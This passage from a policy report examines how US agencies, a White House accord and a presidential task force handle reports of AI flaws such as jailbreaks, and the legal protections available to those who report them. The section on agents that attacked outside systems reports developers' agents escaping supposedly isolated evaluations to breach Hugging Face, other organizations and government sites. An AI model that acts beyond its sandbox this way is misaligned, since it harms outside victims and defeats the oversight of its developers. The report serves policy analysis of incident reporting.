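Treasury's leading role also drew criticism. It leads partly because large banks were among the first users of Mythos, but Moussouris pointed out that researchers and vendors have decades of trust in CERT/CC and working relationships with CISA, and neither with Treasury. K&L Gates notes that the Software Engineering Institute is a federally funded research center sponsored by the Defense Department, and that such centers can work for other agencies only within limits. But they must also avoid conflicts of interest and generally can't compete with private companies, which gives firms some reason to trust the institute with their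 secrets.

The reports themselves have only conditional legal protection. K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that submitting a report through a university's platform counts as sharing it with the federal government under the 2015 Information Sharing Act, which Congress was renewing only for short periods. The firm suggests looking into a separate program for critical infrastructure information, which protects approved submissions from public-records requests and regulatory use.

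Individual finders rely on a weaker protection, a Justice Department policy revised in May 2022 that tells federal prosecutors to decline hacking charges over good-faith security research. It doesn't stop a company from suing or affect state laws, and any administration can change it. These limits matter more because Section 4 of Trump's order tells the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Because the policy refers to security research, it also offers little obvious protection to someone who tests a model for discriminatory answers.

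### Agents that attacked outside systems

Several real cases of flaw D involved developers' own agents. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed on July 16 that it had been attacked. On July 20 OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its August report. The agents were in a cyber evaluation and were supposed to be isolated. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. By September 25 OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites, according to the Associated Press. These dates of discovery and public disclosure don't establish when any company told a federal agency or which office it used. In September Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

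The Hugging Face case shows why a channel for ordinary cyber incidents can miss a flaw like this. Hugging Face knew about the attack four days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own agents. If Hugging Face had reported to CISA on July 16, it could have described what happened to its servers, but the defect was in OpenAI's agents and test environment. OpenAI had that information, and no federal office had yet asked developers for it. The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on October 16 would have covered what OpenAI knew, as a case of an agent acting without instructions during an evaluation.

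Anthropic's case involved a longer delay, with roughly three months between the earliest breaches and the public disclosure, though the company may not have known about the breaches for all that time. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery, like the seven-day deadline in Moran's bill, wouldn't start until the developer noticed the breach. Until then, the victim's report may be the only early warning, and someone would have to recognize from it that an AI agent was responsible.

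### The September accord

On September 29, four days after the news about government sites, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes described commitments on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and a court couldn't enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

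These commitments concern how a company supervises itself and don't require it to notify the government. An auditor might discover that a developer had kept quiet about a dangerous jailbreak, and a board committee might insist on telling someone, but a company could presumably honor both commitments and report nothing. Some firms whose reports would matter are also not signatories, such as Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the government and whose Copilot was vulnerable to one of the 2025 jailbreaks.

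### What the task force has promised

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced five days later, came closer to covering reports of AI flaws. In October, its plan included notices to the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". At its November 12 meeting, members heard about progress on national standards under which developers would report safety incidents.

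The October plan is important because it lists jailbreaks separately from breaches and hacks, which avoids the argument over whether they are vulnerabilities. CISA's playbook mostly excludes jailbreaks, and the AI Action Plan left their status unclear. Under the October plan, a developer reporting flaw B would not have to claim that anyone had broken into a system.

But a working channel would need much more than one word. People jailbreak chatbots constantly, often for amusement, and a government office notified of every success would learn very little. Useful standards would have to specify how dangerous the output must be, how reliably the technique must work, and whether a test result counts as well as an actual case of misuse. They would also have to specify who sends the notice. If only developers do, the notices would not help an outside researcher whose report a developer ignores.

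| Arrangement | Status by December 4, 2026 | Voluntary? | Harmful model behavior covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Operating since July | Yes | None as such |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Published October 16 | Yes | Agents acting without instructions, mainly in training and evaluation |
| White House accord | Signed September 29 | Yes | No known duty to report it |
| Notices of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | Planned | Not settled publicly | Jailbreaks; possibly more under "other issues" |
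| National standards for safety incidents | Under discussion | Not settled publicly | Depends on the definition |

For the last two rows, the administration's record suggests a voluntary scheme, since Trump has ruled out licensing and made almost everything else in this field optional. A company that volunteered notice of a jailbreak would be telling a government that buys its products, and might investigate it, that its safeguards had failed. The 2015 Act might not protect the company when it did so. The November meeting discussed similar legal fears, but for infrastructure companies that disclose vulnerabilities and attacks. Developers reporting jailbreaks have the same problem, with less existing law to help them.

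Flaw C could qualify for a notice only as one of the "other issues" or as a "safety incident". If a widely used chatbot repeatedly recommended harmful doses, that would be a safety incident in the ordinary sense. But the task force's public work has centered on cybersecurity and on events like the summer's runaway agents, so a notice about biased career advice seems very unlikely.

### CISA's place in the new arrangements

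CISA already runs a reporting desk, but Geller reported that the public account of the task force still did not mention the agency in early November. Experts thought this omission could hurt the task force's work with infrastructure operators. The task force may yet involve CISA behind the scenes, but an unpublicized role would do little to help operators know whom to call.

The pattern had begun before the task force existed. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that CISA had played a secondary role in the response to the hacking abilities of Mythos and similar models. Nick Andersen, the agency's acting director, had joined early calls led by the national cyber director's office, but one source said he had little influence on the process. The same source blamed a lack of resources and leadership. Stamos wanted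 the government to restaff CISA and rebuild the agency's relationships with industry instead of creating new bodies, noting that Congress had assigned CISA to spread word about vulnerabilities.

Officials have described a larger role for CISA in Gold Eagle. The agency's fact sheet of August 14 said it was helping to run the clearinghouse, and GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* quotes the agency calling Gold Eagle "a powerful additional source of vulnerability reporting at scale". CISA also wrote the October practices on runaway agents with two co-authors. It was therefore involved in the existing arrangements but had no visible role in designing the notices that would cover jailbreaks.

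Without CISA, the task force may find it easier to ask for reports of jailbreaks, because CISA excluded AI safety from its playbook. But CISA also has an encrypted reporting form, procedures for removing a company's identifying details and experience warning other organizations. The task force would have to borrow these or build its own before a notice of a jailbreak could much help anyone but the recipient.
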